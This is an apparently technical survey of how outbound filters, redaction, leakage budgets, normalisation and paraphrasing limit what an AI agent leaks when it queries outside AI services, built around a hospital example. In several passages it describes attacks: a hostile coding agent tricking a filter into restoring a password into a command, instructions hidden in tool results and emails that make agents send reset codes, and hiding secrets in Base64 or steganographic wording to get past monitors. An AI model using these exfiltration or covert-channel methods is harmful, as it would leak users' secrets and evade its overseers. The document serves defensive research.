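In the hospital's query, Pookie would probably hide only two of the six sensitive items. Its randomness check should catch the AWS key, and it would recognise db7.internal if someone had listed the hospital's host names. But OVHcloud warns that a passphrase made of ordinary words can get through, so Pookie may miss harbour-lamp. It doesn't look for people's names, because adding name recognition raised the processing time per request from about 200 milliseconds to 30 seconds. The staff number and the phrase about the cardiologist match none of its patterns.

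Restoration also creates a new way to leak. Suppose the hospital's filter has replaced the password with [SECRET_1]. A hostile coding agent could reply with a "connection test" that sends [SECRET_1] to its own server. The filter would put the real password, harbour-lamp, into the command, and the hospital's agent would run it, sending the password to that server. OVHcloud lists leaks after restoration among Pookie's known limits. A safer filter would restore a secret only in commands that connect to an approved address, or would leave it out and let separate code supply it.

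### Surrogates and altered names

A program that searches an answer for exact labels will miss any label that the receiver has changed, for example by writing it in lower case or dropping an underscore. A label can also arrive in two pieces, in which case Pookie has to hold back part of the answer. Surrogates are harder to restore because they look like ordinary words, and a model will naturally shorten "Ashley Wise" to "Ms Wise".

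*SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) describes a proxy, released in June, that runs on the user's device and replaces 22 types of personal data with surrogates, which are invented values of the same type. The proxy then restores the original values in the answer in three passes. It first looks for each complete surrogate. If it doesn't find one, it looks for the surrogate's separate words, so "Ms Wise" can become "Ms Whitfield". Finally, it accepts near matches.

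The second pass skips any surrogate that the first pass found, because otherwise it would change "Ashley County" to "Dana County". But if an answer uses "Ashley Wise" once and "Ms Wise" after that, the proxy restores the full name and leaves the invented surname in the later mentions. Jathanna reports no restoration failures, but the measure probably wouldn't count this one, because it counts a surrogate as restored once the first pass has found it.

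The proxy also keeps two copies of each conversation. The user sees the copy with the real values, and the model receives the one with surrogates, so the history the client resends contains surrogates too.

Jathanna tested the detector on 1,124 queries and reports an F1 of 98.87%. The proxy scored 98.71% on the 11 types of data that Presidio can also find, and Presidio scored 89.05%. These scores would probably be lower in real use, because Claude Sonnet generated the queries and Jathanna chose the detector's thresholds on the same queries. Jathanna also reports that none of the labelled values reached the model, although the detector missed some of them. This is possible if most of the counted misses were detections that covered slightly too much or too little text, but the paper doesn't reconcile the two results.

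In a further trial, Claude Haiku was asked to recover the personal values from 100 cleaned queries, which had originally contained 196 of them. It was told that a proxy had replaced the values and which types of data were involved. It recovered none of the values replaced with surrogates and three of those replaced with Presidio's placeholders (one name and two places). Jathanna suggests that a placeholder shows the attacker where to guess, while a surrogate looks like a genuine value.

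The trial is too small to show that surrogates are safer. If the two methods were equally good, all three recoveries would involve placeholders one time in eight. Finding none in 196 is also compatible with a true recovery rate of about 1.5%, the rate measured for placeholders. The attacker was a single small model without web search. A recovery counted only if the answer contained the exact original value, so working out that the writer was a cardiologist in western Scotland would not have counted.

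Jathanna argues that a larger model would do no better, because an invented value has no statistical connection to the real one. That is true of invented names, but not of all the proxy's replacements. When a user asks for a pharmacy near a street address, the proxy moves the house number by between two and eight so that the answer stays useful. With this rule, a receiver can narrow the real house number to at most 14 possibilities. The argument also doesn't cover the rest of the message, as Jathanna acknowledges with an example similar to the hospital's, a query from the only radiologist at a regional hospital.

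### Keeping the register over many turns

Each tool result brings new values into an agent's task. A local model can judge which of them are private, but it may forget a label or assign it to the wrong value. The *PAAC* system (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, May 2026) therefore lets the model only propose what to hide and leaves the replacing to ordinary code.

A remote model plans the task, and a small local model, Qwen3-4B, reads the real data. At each turn, the local model receives the new text and the user's written list of what counts as private. It proposes items to hide, a label for each, and a cleaned version of the text. Code then puts the values back into the cleaned version and checks that the result is identical to the original. If it isn't, the code keeps only the proposed values that occur in the text. It adds them to a register from which nothing is deleted, and replaces every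 registered value wherever it appears. When the remote model asks for a tool, the code restores the values in that request and runs the tool. The local model then summarises the result for the next turn.

With its strictest privacy list, PAAC let 15.7% of the private items reach the remote model in a set of airline customer-service tasks and 16.2% in a set of retail tasks. A version of PAPILLON adapted for tools let through about 95% in both, and in one example it returned a sentence with all three names still in it. PAPILLON let through 7.5% in its original test, and the adapted version did worse partly because a smaller model did the rewriting and the private items included things like order numbers. PAAC's strict list also lowered its success rate on the retail tasks from 89.8% to 58.5%. On questions about everyday facts, PAAC let through 42% of the private items, while a simple pattern-based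 filter let through 6.3%.

PAAC's labels also solve a problem with calculations. Suppose Alice has $1,234 in the bank, pays $1,000 in rent and wants to know what is left. If a filter changes the amounts to $1,500 and $980, the remote model returns $520. That number isn't in the table, so the filter can't restore it. If the filter sends BALANCE and RENT instead, the remote model can't subtract them itself and has to call a subtraction tool, which runs on the user's device with the real amounts. On school arithmetic problems, PAAC got 99.3% right. A system that changed the numbers got between 1.3% and 3.3% right, unless it ran every calculation a second time on the real values.

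This works only if a tool exists for the missing step. A remote model can't use its own knowledge to plan a journey from [CITY_1] to [CITY_2], so it needs a local map or flight search. PAAC can also give the same label to two different things, such as a "20" that is a price in one sentence and a "20" that is a quantity in another.

Yuan and colleagues also hid instructions in tool results to make the local model reveal private data, and at most 0.2% of the private values leaked. A value that entered the register on the first turn stays hidden even if an attacker later takes over the local model. But the register recognises only exact strings, so a compromised model that wrote harbour-lamp in Base64 in its summary would get the value through. The trial doesn't measure how often an attacker could achieve that, because its hidden instructions were to copy values word for word.

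### Random noise in every word

All the methods so far need a detector. *Protecting User Prompts via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (Batan Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues, March 2026) describes a method that instead changes characters at random throughout the text. The remote model then repairs the text as well as it can and carries out the task. It should be able to repair common words from context, but not rare names and numbers.

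Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much an output can reveal about the input. Here it means that for any two characters x and x′ and any output y,

Pr[x becomes y] ≤ e^ε × Pr[x′ becomes y]

where a smaller ε means more noise. The method uses the 94 printable characters other than the space. It keeps each character with probability

e^ε / (93 + e^ε)

and otherwise replaces it with one of the other 93, chosen at random. Batan Arachchige and colleagues tested this on 1,304 medical records, with GPT-4o mini repairing the text:

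| ε | Characters kept | Sensitive words restored | Other words restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37% | 0.01% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 61% | 6.0% | 42.9% |
| 5.5 | 72% | 17.9% | 70.0% |
| 6 | 81% | 33.9% | 83.1% |
| 7 | 92% | 74.1% | 92.5% |

They recommend 5.5 for this model. At that setting, the AWS key has about one chance in 400,000 of arriving unchanged, and a model has no clues for reconstructing it if it is altered. The password, harbour-lamp, is less safe. On average, three or four of its twelve characters would change, but it consists of two common words, which models repair well.

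The formal guarantee is weak at this setting. The values of ε add up over the characters of a word, so the total for a twelve-character password is 66, and e^66 is too large to rule anything out. The evidence for protection is therefore the models' poor performance in the experiment. Batan Arachchige and colleagues point out that an attacker with a list of candidates could do better. About nine of the 13 letters in Dana Whitfield's name would survive, which is enough to pick it out of a staff directory.

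The values of ε also add up over repeated messages. If the hospital's agent resends its conversation history and the filter adds new noise each time, the receiver can compare the copies and take the most common character at each position. With ten copies, this would recover the whole AWS key about 99% of the time. To prevent this, the filter has to save the first noisy version and resend it.

Batan Arachchige and colleagues compared the noise method with Presidio by having the remote model summarise the protected texts. Summaries of Presidio's output were generally close to those of the original texts, because Presidio leaves most words alone. The noise method can be adjusted to the risk, while Presidio offered a single result. The noise method also distorts identifiers that Presidio doesn't recognise, such as "j.holmes ext 74219". But noise is a poor choice for the hospital's query, because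 damaged words do more harm in a command than in a text to be summarised. A coding agent that receives `psql -h` as `psqK -j` can't tell whether the filter or the user made the mistake.

### What repeated labels reveal

A label that stays the same across messages lets the receiver connect them, so one missed detail can identify the person in all of them. Suppose the hospital's agent uses the label [PERSON_7F] when it asks about a payroll error in March, a sick leave request in May and a failed export in November. None of the messages contains a name, but if the November message mentions the only cardiologist in Oban, the receiver can identify Dana Whitfield and then also knows about the payroll error and the sick leave.

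OVHcloud acknowledges that a provider can see which values repeat. Pookie computes each label from the value and one master key, so the label apparently stays the same as long as the key does, even after the table entry has expired. The label also seems to be the same for every user, so the provider can tell when two employees ask about the same server.

Using a fresh label in every message would prevent this, but the receiver couldn't follow the conversation. If db7.internal is [HOST_1] in the first message and [HOST_4] in the third, the coding agent will infer that the hospital has moved to another server. Fresh labels also give little protection within a conversation if the client resends the whole history, because the receiver can already tell that the messages belong together.

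Changing the labels between tasks is a reasonable compromise. Waterwall's *Redaction Model* describes a tool that uses a new key each time the program starts, so labels stay consistent within a session but can't be matched with those in the next. The hospital could use a new key for each task and each receiver, which would also stop two receivers from matching their records by label. However, an agent that resumes an old task would need the old key and table. New labels also don't hide other details that repeat, such as an unusual error message or the hospital's account with the provider.

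### Replaced data under EU law

European law calls data pseudonymised if nobody can connect it to a person without extra information that the holder keeps separately. A query with placeholders fits this description when the sender keeps the table. In *EDPS v SRB*, on 4 September 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the previously disputed question of whether such data still counts as personal data for a receiver without the table.

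After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed and was put into resolution in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, had to decide whether to compensate former shareholders and creditors, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). Datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* reports that the SRB collected comments from them and replaced their names with random codes that only it could link back. The SRB then shared data with the consultancy Deloitte without having told them that Deloitte would receive it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that this broke the duty to inform them. The General Court annulled the EDPS's decision in 2023, but the Court of Justice set the annulment aside.

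The Court held that pseudonymised data isn't automatically personal data for everyone. It depends on circumstances such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data*. Chiara (2025) calls this a relative approach in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*. But the sender's duty to tell people who the recipients of their data will be depends on the sender's own position when it collects the data, according to Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025). Since the SRB could identify the people who had commented, it had to name Deloitte as a recipient, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The Court also held that the comments related to the people who wrote them because they expressed personal opinions. If the hospital's agent quotes a staff member's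 complaint in a query, the complaint would probably be treated the same way.

The hospital therefore cannot treat its query as anonymous just because it has replaced the names. It can still identify Dana Whitfield, so the query remains personal data for the hospital, which means it needs a legal basis for sending the data and must tell staff and patients about the recipients. Letting the table expire after 72 hours probably changes nothing, because the hospital could still rebuild the link from its staff records.

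Whether the data is personal in the hands of the company behind the coding agent depends on the rest of the text. If the query contains only labels and an error message, the company may have no reasonable way to identify anyone, and the data may not be personal. If the phrase about the only cardiologist in Oban gets through, a web search is enough to identify the person. The company can also identify someone if a repeated label lets it connect the query with earlier ones.

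The judgment concerns Regulation 2018/1725, which covers the EU's own institutions. In *CJEU clarifies concept of personal data for a transfer of pseudonymised data*, A&O Shearman notes that this regulation closely follows the General Data Protection Regulation, which applies to companies and hospitals, and expects the ruling to set a precedent under that law too. The Court didn't rule on AI agents. What a recipient can "reasonably" do will also change as searching becomes easier.

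## What a length limit stops

Nearly every method so far depends on recognising sensitive text, so a compromised sender can evade it by disguising that text. A length limit only counts characters, so it applies the same way to a password, the same password in Base64 and a harmless question. It can't detect secrets, but it restricts how much one message can contain.

### How much fits into 500 characters

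A message's capacity for hidden information depends on how many different messages the sender could have sent instead. If the filter would pass any of N possible messages, the capacity is

C = log₂ N

A message that can only be "yes" or "no" carries one bit, and a message with 1,024 possible forms carries ten. Text of n characters from an alphabet of A symbols has N = Aⁿ possible forms, so it carries C = n × log₂ A bits.

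Suppose the hospital's filter limits each query to 500 characters. Base64 uses 64 symbols, so each character carries 6 bits and a query can carry 500 × 6 = 3,000 bits. An AWS secret key has 40 characters, or 240 bits at the same rate, so twelve keys fit into one query.

The capacity is much lower if the filter passes only text that reads like ordinary prose. If such text can hide one bit per word, and a word and its space take up six characters, a 500-character query has about 83 words and carries about 83 bits, so an AWS key needs three queries. One bit per word is only an assumption to make the arithmetic possible. At two bits per word, the numbers in the last column below would roughly halve, except that nothing takes less than one query.

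| What the attacker takes | Size in bits | Queries at 6 bits per character | Queries at 1 bit per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| A six-digit login code | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| An AWS secret key | 240 | 1 | 3 |
| A 10-kilobyte configuration file | 80,000 | 27 | 964 |
| A one-megabyte file | 8,000,000 | 2,667 | about 96,000 |

At one query a minute, the one-megabyte file takes just under two days at the higher rate and 67 days at the lower one. Compressing the file first would shorten both times. The limit slows bulk theft, which gives the hospital time to notice the traffic, but it barely hinders theft of a key.

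A length limit does equally little about a key that an honest sender includes by mistake. The hospital's query contains all six sensitive items in fewer than 200 characters, so it would pass. The limit does help when an honest sender attaches far too much, as the coding assistant did when it sent an outside service a whole configuration file of production passwords. A 500-character limit would have kept most of that file from being sent.

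How much data a length limit lets through depends on whether it counts characters or bytes. Unicode, the standard that covers the world's writing systems, has more than 150,000 characters, so each one can carry about 17.2 bits. If the filter accepts all of them, 500 characters can carry about 8,600 bits, while 500 bytes can carry at most 4,000. The limit also has to cover the whole outgoing message, including attachments and tool arguments, because these can be long even when the prompt is short.

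### Facts smaller than a key

Many private facts take far fewer bits to send than a password. Whether Dana Whitfield has a particular illness is one bit. Any message that the sender can phrase in two ways can carry that bit, so no length limit can block it unless the sender stays silent. Identifying which of the hospital's 4,000 employees a complaint is about takes 12 bits, which is two characters of Base64 or twelve words of prose at the assumed rate.

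A message that carries at most b bits can multiply an observer's best chance of guessing a secret in one try by at most 2^b. With b bits there are only 2^b different messages, and the observer can prepare one guess for each. If the secret's most likely value has probability p, each guess is right with probability at most p, so the chance that the secret is among them is at most 2^b × p.

The chance p of guessing a random six-digit code is one in a million. One leaked bit raises it to at most one in 500,000, and ten bits raise it to at most about one in 977. Twenty bits are enough to reveal the whole code, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. A single 500-character query in ordinary prose could carry four such codes.

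Smith (2011) surveys a theory that measures leakage by the chance of guessing a secret correctly in one try. The more familiar measure, the average amount of information leaked, can make a dangerous leak look harmless. Suppose a faulty filter lets an entire AWS key through one time in ten and reveals nothing the other nine times. It leaks about 24 bits on average, a tenth of the key, but a thief has a 10% chance of getting the whole key.

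The rule gives no protection to a fact with only a few possible values. If one employee in a hundred has the illness, an observer who guesses "no" about Dana Whitfield is already right 99% of the time, and the rule allows that to rise to 100% after one leaked bit. The rule also covers only one guess. If harbour-lamp is two words from a list of 10,000, there are 100 million possible passwords, and ten leaked bits leave about 98,000 of them. A database that locks the account after five wrong attempts is still fairly safe, but a thief who has copied its password file can try all 98,000 on another computer, probably within minutes.

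The AWS key withstands partial leaks much better. After one query in ordinary prose, 157 of its 240 bits are still unknown. After two, 74 bits are still unknown, and nobody could try 2^74 keys against Amazon's servers. The third query completes the key, so the length limit protects it only if something stops the sender after the second.

### Limiting the number of messages

The total that can leak is the capacity of one message times the number of messages. If the hospital also limits its agent to 20 queries a day, the AWS key still leaks on the first day, but the one-megabyte file takes 133 days to leak at the higher rate, instead of two, and about 13 years at the lower rate.

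A daily limit resets every morning, so leaks add up over days if the secret stays the same. Suppose the hospital replaces the key every 90 days and wants at least 80 of its 240 bits to remain unknown until then. The agent can send 1,800 queries in that time, so each may leak at most 160 / 1,800 ≈ 0.09 bits on average. No length limit can keep leaks that small, since even a choice between "yes" and "no" can carry a full bit. Replacing the key more often helps because anything leaked about the old key becomes useless.

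The count also has to cover queries from every copy of the agent and to every receiver that might share data with another, because ten copies with a limit of 20 queries each can send 200.

A limit on the number of messages also doesn't restrict what each message contains. The formal study *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, November 2026) includes two examples of an agent that may send one message per run. The agent's fixed plan includes sending the user's calendar in reply to a meeting request, and the agent also has access to a password reset code. A monitor checks every message against the limit.

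In the Budget Race example, the agent reads an attacker's email before it sends the calendar. An instruction hidden in the email makes it send the reset code first. This uses up the one message it is allowed, so the monitor blocks the calendar reply. The monitor has enforced the limit correctly, but the attacker has the code. In Budget First, the agent sends the calendar before it reads the email. This uses up its one message, so the monitor blocks anything the hidden instruction then makes it try to send.

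Dongol proved both results in Isabelle, a program that checks proofs, and recommends that agents use such budgets before untrusted content arrives. An agent that asks another agent for help can follow this advice only for its first query, because the receiver's answer is untrusted content. The proofs also don't cover a longer exchange with a hostile receiver, because Dongol's model leaves out any tool whose reply depends on what the agent sent, and another agent's replies do.

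A person can approve messages instead of just counting them, but the approval has to cover the exact text. Dongol shows that general permission to send one message fails in the same way as Budget Race, because the attacker's message can use up the permission first. When the user approves the wording, only that wording can leave. Timing may still reveal a little information. If the private value the attacker wants equals the approved reply, the injected message matches the approval and leaves one step earlier than planned, so an attacker who can time the messages learns that the value and the reply are equal.

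Whether a message arrives at all can also reveal information. In another of Dongol's examples, the monitor lets the agent fetch only one harmless web address. An attacker can make the agent request that address if a secret is 0 and a forbidden one if it isn't, so a request goes out only when the secret is 0. This leaks one bit per run, which a filter that only measures message length doesn't count.

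### Limits on leaks before AI agents

The idea of limiting a leak instead of detecting it is more than fifty years old. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who gives data to somebody else's program and wants to be sure that it can't pass the data to the program's owner. Some routes are easy to find, such as a file that the owner can read later. Others are covert channels, which nobody designed for communication. For instance, a program can slow the computer down in a pattern that another program can measure.

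One of Lampson's examples closely resembles an agent's query. The program has to send its owner a bill for the work, and it can encode the customer's data in the amounts. Even if the customer restricts the bill's form, it can still carry "a few bits or tens of bits". To reduce this to zero, Lampson proposed that the customer determine the bill in advance and the program only accept or refuse the job. For customers who can tolerate some leakage, Lampson suggested a less demanding alternative, limiting the capacity of the covert channels.

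In December 1985, the US Department of Defense included limits on covert channels in its criteria for judging whether a computer system is secure. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a chapter of the criteria, classes a rate above 100 bits per second as high, because many terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It allows rates below 1 bit per second in most settings, and recommends that the system be able to record the use of any channel that may exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds. Slow channels are allowed because closing them often makes the computer slower for its legitimate users.

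At 1 bit per second, a one-megabyte file takes about 93 days to leak, but an AWS key takes four minutes. At 1 bit every 10 seconds, the key takes 40 minutes. In *Covert Channels*, a paper from the US Naval Research Laboratory, Moskowitz and Kang argue that capacity alone is not enough to judge how dangerous a channel is, and propose a further measure, the small message criterion. A key is a small message that a slow channel can carry in full.

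A length limit is hard to apply to ordinary web traffic because most of the traffic is harmless. Borders and Prakash, in *Towards Quantification of Network-Based Information Leaks via HTTP*, recorded half an hour of browsing on a social network. The browser sent more than 1.3 megabytes, as much data as about 195,000 credit card numbers. A raw byte limit high enough to allow this would catch only very large thefts.

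They therefore subtracted everything that an outsider could have predicted. A browser repeats its version number in every request, so a program can count it once. If the user clicks one of n links on a page, the request may contain a long web address, but the choice reveals at most log₂ n bits, which is 5 bits for a page with 32 links. In six browsing sessions, between 0.3% and 6% of the raw bytes remained. In some sessions this was still an overestimate, because their program couldn't work out which addresses a page's scripts would request and had to count those in full. *Quantifying Information Leaks in Outbound Web Traffic* (Borders and Prakash, 2009) developed the approach further. Borders's patent application from the same year, *Method, system and computer program product for comparing or measuring information content*, reports that the algorithms could discount 98.5% of the measured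 bytes.

Borders and Prakash note that email gains much less from this method, because most of the information is in the body, where the writer can put anything. An agent's query is more like an email than a click. But the method does solve a problem that arises when the client resends the whole conversation with each query. After ten exchanges, a query with one new sentence could exceed the limit. If the filter keeps a copy of what the receiver already has and compares the resent part with it, it can count only the new sentence and any changes to the old text.

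### A budget for what an answer reveals

*Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to text that a model writes. Its system, ADLER, published in October, sets a leakage budget, which limits the total information that may reach the receiver. Only the difference that the private data makes to the text counts against this budget.

A small local model reads the user's private document, and a large model in the cloud does not. The two write an answer together:

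1. The user's device sends the cloud model a version of the request that the user has approved, such as the question without the document.
2. The cloud model proposes the next few tokens of the answer. For each position, it also returns the probabilities of the 64 likeliest tokens.
3. The local model raises the probabilities of tokens that the document supports, and the device draws the next token at random from the adjusted list.
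4. If that token differs from the cloud model's proposal, the device sends the answer so far, and the cloud model continues from there.

The cloud receives the approved request and parts of the answer, but nothing else. Before drawing each token, the device calculates a charge:

charge = Σ μ(x) × ln(μ(x) / p(x))

The sum is over all possible tokens x, where p(x) is the token's probability without the document and μ(x) is its probability after the adjustment. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Suppose the next token is the first digit of a secret code. Without the document, each of the ten digits has a probability of 0.1. If the document makes the right digit certain, the charge is ln 10, or 2.3 nats, and the total for six such digits is 13.8 nats. If the local model doesn't change the probabilities, the charge is zero. Once the answer has used up its budget, the device stops adjusting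 the cloud model's probabilities and uses them unchanged.

Yuan and colleagues tested this by hiding a random six-digit code in each of 96 documents and asking for the code in half of them. They compared ADLER with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a large model in which a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model accepts or replaces them. In the version they tested, the small model had read the document.

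| Method | Answers containing the code (of 48) | Whole code reached the cloud outside the answer (of 48) | Guaranteed limit on the cloud's chance of guessing the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document sent | 48 | 48 | none |
| Speculative decoding | 0 | 5 | none |
| ADLER, no budget limit | 46 | 0 | none |
| ADLER, 16 nats | 0 | 0 | none |
| ADLER, 4 nats | 0 | 0 | 34% |

With speculative decoding, the code never appeared in an answer, but in five cases the small model wrote it in a draft, which the cloud received and then rejected. Checking only the finished answers would have missed these leaks. ADLER sends no drafts, and Yuan and colleagues prove that its messages never reveal more than the answer does, even to a malicious cloud. The proof doesn't cover the timing of the messages.

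A 16-nat budget does not guarantee any protection for a six-digit code. The code contains only 13.8 nats, so an answer within the budget could reveal all of it. None of the 48 answers did, but a different model or different questions could produce one that does.

The 34% at 4 nats is so high because ADLER's budget limits an average, which can stay low even when a whole secret sometimes gets through, as with the faulty filter that lets a whole key through one time in ten. An answer that reveals the entire code a third of the time and nothing otherwise reveals about 4 nats on average. If 4 nats, or 5.8 bits, were the most any message could carry, the rule for guessing would limit the chance of a correct guess to about 55 in a million. Yuan and colleagues calculate that limiting the chance to one in a thousand would require an ADLER budget of 0.006 nats, which leaves the answer almost no room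 to use the document.

Budgets also add up across answers about the same document. With 4 nats per answer, their formula gives these limits for the six-digit code:

| Answers | Total budget | Highest possible chance of guessing the code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 nats | 34% |
| 2 | 8 nats | 63% |
| 3 | 12 nats | 89% |
| 4 | 16 nats | 100% |

A length limit protects longer secrets better. An AWS key contains about 166 nats, so even a 16-nat budget limits the chance of obtaining the whole key to about 10%. That chance is still far too high for a key to a hospital's cloud account, which is another reason to keep keys away from the model altogether.

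The budget has an advantage over the other methods when an attacker has taken over the local model. Its limit doesn't depend on how that model adjusts the probabilities, so it should hold even if the model follows hidden instructions. For this to work, separate code must draw the tokens and keep the ledger. The compromised model also must not influence the approved request, because ADLER doesn't count that request against the budget.

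The hospital couldn't simply add ADLER to an agent that sends queries to another company's agent, because the receiver has to return token probabilities and continue a partly written answer. Yuan and colleagues say that software for running open models offers these features, but hosted services currently offer only some of them. The sender writes an ordinary query in full and sends it at once, so the filter has no comparable set of probabilities to measure against. The filter could use a local model to estimate how predictable the text would have been without the private data, but none of these studies tested that.

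### Cutting before redacting

A filter that shortens long messages before searching them can expose a secret it would otherwise have caught. Suppose it cuts the hospital's query at 500 characters, and the AWS key starts at character 464. The cut removes the key's last three characters. The rule needs 40 characters to match and only 37 remain, so the filter sends those 37.

Each of the three missing characters has 64 possible values, so there are 64³ = 262,144 ways to complete the key. A thief who also has the matching key ID could try them all in a little over seven hours at ten attempts per second, unless Amazon blocked the attempts. Cutting the key short removes 18 of its 240 bits and stops the filter's own detector from recognizing it.

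Other secrets lose even less when they are cut short. A thief can recalculate the six-character checksum at the end of a GitHub token, so cutting off part of the checksum removes nothing secret. If a password is cut to "harbour-la", most people could guess the remaining two letters. The filter can't match the shortened password against its list of known passwords, because the list contains only the fingerprint of the complete password.

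The filter should therefore search and redact the complete text before shortening it. It should measure the length after redaction, because a placeholder may be longer than the value it replaced. It also shouldn't cut through a placeholder, since the program that restores the real values can't look up a fragment such as "[PERS". Rejecting an overlong query and asking the sender for a shorter one avoids all of these problems, and the sender is better placed than the filter to choose what to keep.

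Length limits can also cause a filter to miss sensitive text. Some detectors read only the first part of a long message, so if the filter sends the whole message, the rest goes out unchecked. An agent may also split a long query into several short ones to stay within a limit. If the split falls inside a key, neither half matches the filter's rule for keys, but the receiver can put them together. To catch this, the filter has to join each new message to the end of the previous one and search the combined text. It will already have sent the first half of the key, but it can still hold back the second.

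A test that puts a key in the middle of a short message rarely reveals these faults. A tester can look for them by placing the same key at 40 successive positions around the limit, so that the cut falls at a different character each time, and checking whether any part of the key gets through.

### What a tight limit removes

A limit on information also removes information that the receiver needs. Yuan and colleagues measured this on school arithmetic problems, replacing every number in the cloud model's copy with a label. The cloud model alone solved 1.2% of the problems, compared with 87.0% when it received the numbers. With no limit on the budget and a small local model that could read the numbers, ADLER solved 76.9% and used an average of 72 nats per answer.

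Setting a budget removed most of this gain. With a budget of 16 nats, ADLER solved 1.2%, no more than the cloud model alone. In a single run with a budget of 64 nats, it solved 49%. But 64 nats is more than four times the information in a six-digit code, so that budget guarantees no protection for a secret of that size.

Dividing the work differently did better without any budget. The cloud model wrote a short program using the labels in place of numbers, and the user's device ran it on the real numbers. This solved 69.1% of the problems and sent the cloud only the masked question. Likewise, the hospital's coding agent could write a test for the failing export, and the hospital could run it without sending back the output. This works when the task is a calculation or a procedure, but it is less useful when the receiver has to read something, such as an error message, to work out what is wrong.

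Short answers to questions about documents needed much less. Half of them took 10 nats or less with the smallest local model, and on one set of questions a limit of 16 nats kept nearly all the improvement over the cloud model alone. But that improvement was small, from 0.097 to 0.157 on a scale from 0 to 1, while sending the whole document gave a score of 0.354.

A plain length limit can remove the most useful part of a query. When a Python program fails, it usually prints the steps that led to the error before the error itself. A filter that keeps the first 500 characters may therefore send the steps and drop the error. The coding agent then has to ask for it, and each further exchange lets through up to 500 more characters. If a typical error report needs 2,000 characters, one message of that length carries no more text than four messages of 500, and the coding agent can answer the first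 time.

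## Leaving less room for hidden data

A length limit still lets a compromised sender choose any text that fits. The filter can reduce this choice by rewriting messages that look or mean the same into one standard version, or by accepting only messages built from a fixed list of values. Information-flow control instead decides what may leave based on what the sender has read.

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, sort hidden data in text into three classes. Each class needs a different remedy:

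| Class | What carries the hidden data | What can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Invisible characters, look-alike letters, spacing | Normalisation |
| Syntactic | The choice between wordings with the same meaning | Paraphrasing, in part |
| Semantic | The choice of which facts to mention and how to present them | Limits on what the sender may say |

### Normalising characters and spacing

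Two messages can look identical on screen and still consist of different characters. Normalisation replaces such variants with one standard form. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a paper on recognising AI-written text, describes a typical sequence:

1. Replace look-alike letters from other alphabets, using a table.
2. Turn curly quotation marks, dashes and fractions into plain ones.
3. Remove accents from letters.
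4. Remove invisible formatting characters.
5. Reduce each run of spaces to one.

The first step needs its own table because Unicode treats a Cyrillic "a" and a Latin "a" as different letters, so its standard normalisation does not change either one. The whole sequence takes almost no time.

*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) measured how well such cleaning works. Cleaning restored 97% of documents with added invisible characters byte for byte. Look-alike letters were harder to remove. A table of 47 pairs removed 61.8% of the substituted letters, and Unicode's full list removed 98.0%. But the full list also altered clean text, and four of nine AI-text detectors then misclassified more human writing as AI-generated.

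Normalisation can also damage a query. *Institutional Books* (2026), on cleaning scanned books, notes that an invisible space marks possible word breaks in Thai, Khmer and some other languages. *Data interference* (2025) warns that the stronger forms of normalisation turn subscript digits into ordinary ones, which can change the meaning. In Python, the spaces at the start of a line are part of the program. An invisible character may even have caused the fault that the hospital is asking about. If someone copied EMP-20417 from a web page along with an invisible character, the export could fail, but the normalised query would no longer contain that character. The filter should therefore report to the sender what it removed, so that the sender can describe it in words.

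The book project outputs lightly normalised text and uses a heavily normalised copy only to compare passages. An outbound filter could similarly search a heavily normalised copy for secrets but send the lightly normalised text. This improves detection, because an invisible character inside harbour-lamp would otherwise prevent a match. However, any visible variants left in the sent text can still carry hidden data.

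### Decoding and scanning again

Base64 survives normalisation because it consists of ordinary letters and digits. To catch it, the filter looks for strings that could be Base64 or another common encoding, decodes each one and runs its detectors on the result. Decoding aGFyYm91ci1sYW1w gives harbour-lamp, which the filter can match against the hospital's list of known passwords. The result may also be encoded, so the filter should repeat the process a few times and hold back anything it can still decode after that. Normalisation has to come first, because one stray character can spoil the decoding. Many ordinary words are also valid Base64, but they decode to nonsense, which rarely sets off a detector.

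Decoding a string won't reveal the hidden data if the attacker encrypted it first, because the result looks random. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a filter that instead calculates the most data such a string could hold. It subtracts up to 6 bits per Base64 character from the destination's budget, and delays or blocks messages when the budget runs out. This works whatever the string contains, but harmless strings such as commit hashes also use up the budget.

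### Paraphrasing by a trusted model

A trusted model on the sender's side can rewrite each query in its own words. Rephrasing can protect privacy by removing sensitive details. It also replaces the sender's choice of words, which may carry hidden data even in a query with no sensitive details.

Roger and Greenblatt found in 2023 that paraphrasing cut the capacity of the hiding methods they had built to about 3 bits per kilobyte of text, according to *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026). *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy* (2026) reports that paraphrasing cut another method's capacity from about 39 to about 14 bits per kilobyte. At these rates, a 500-character query would carry 1.5 or 7 bits, and a 240-bit AWS key would take 160 or 35 queries. Neither rate is an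 upper limit, because an attacker can design a method to survive paraphrasing. Denamganaï cites one that sends a single bit, which the receiver read correctly more than 90% of the time even after paraphrasing.

Anwar and colleagues tested paraphrasing against all three classes of hidden data. They trained a model to use six methods of secretly revealing an applicant's nationality in summaries of loan applications. A mild paraphraser failed to remove the hidden data for five of the six. A more aggressive one weakened it, but damaged information needed for the loan decision in 12% to 24% of the summaries, depending on the method. It turned yearly expenses into monthly ones in one summary, and changed 12 years of self-employment to "a decade and a half" in another. A similar error in a version number could lead the hospital's coding agent to look for the wrong fault.

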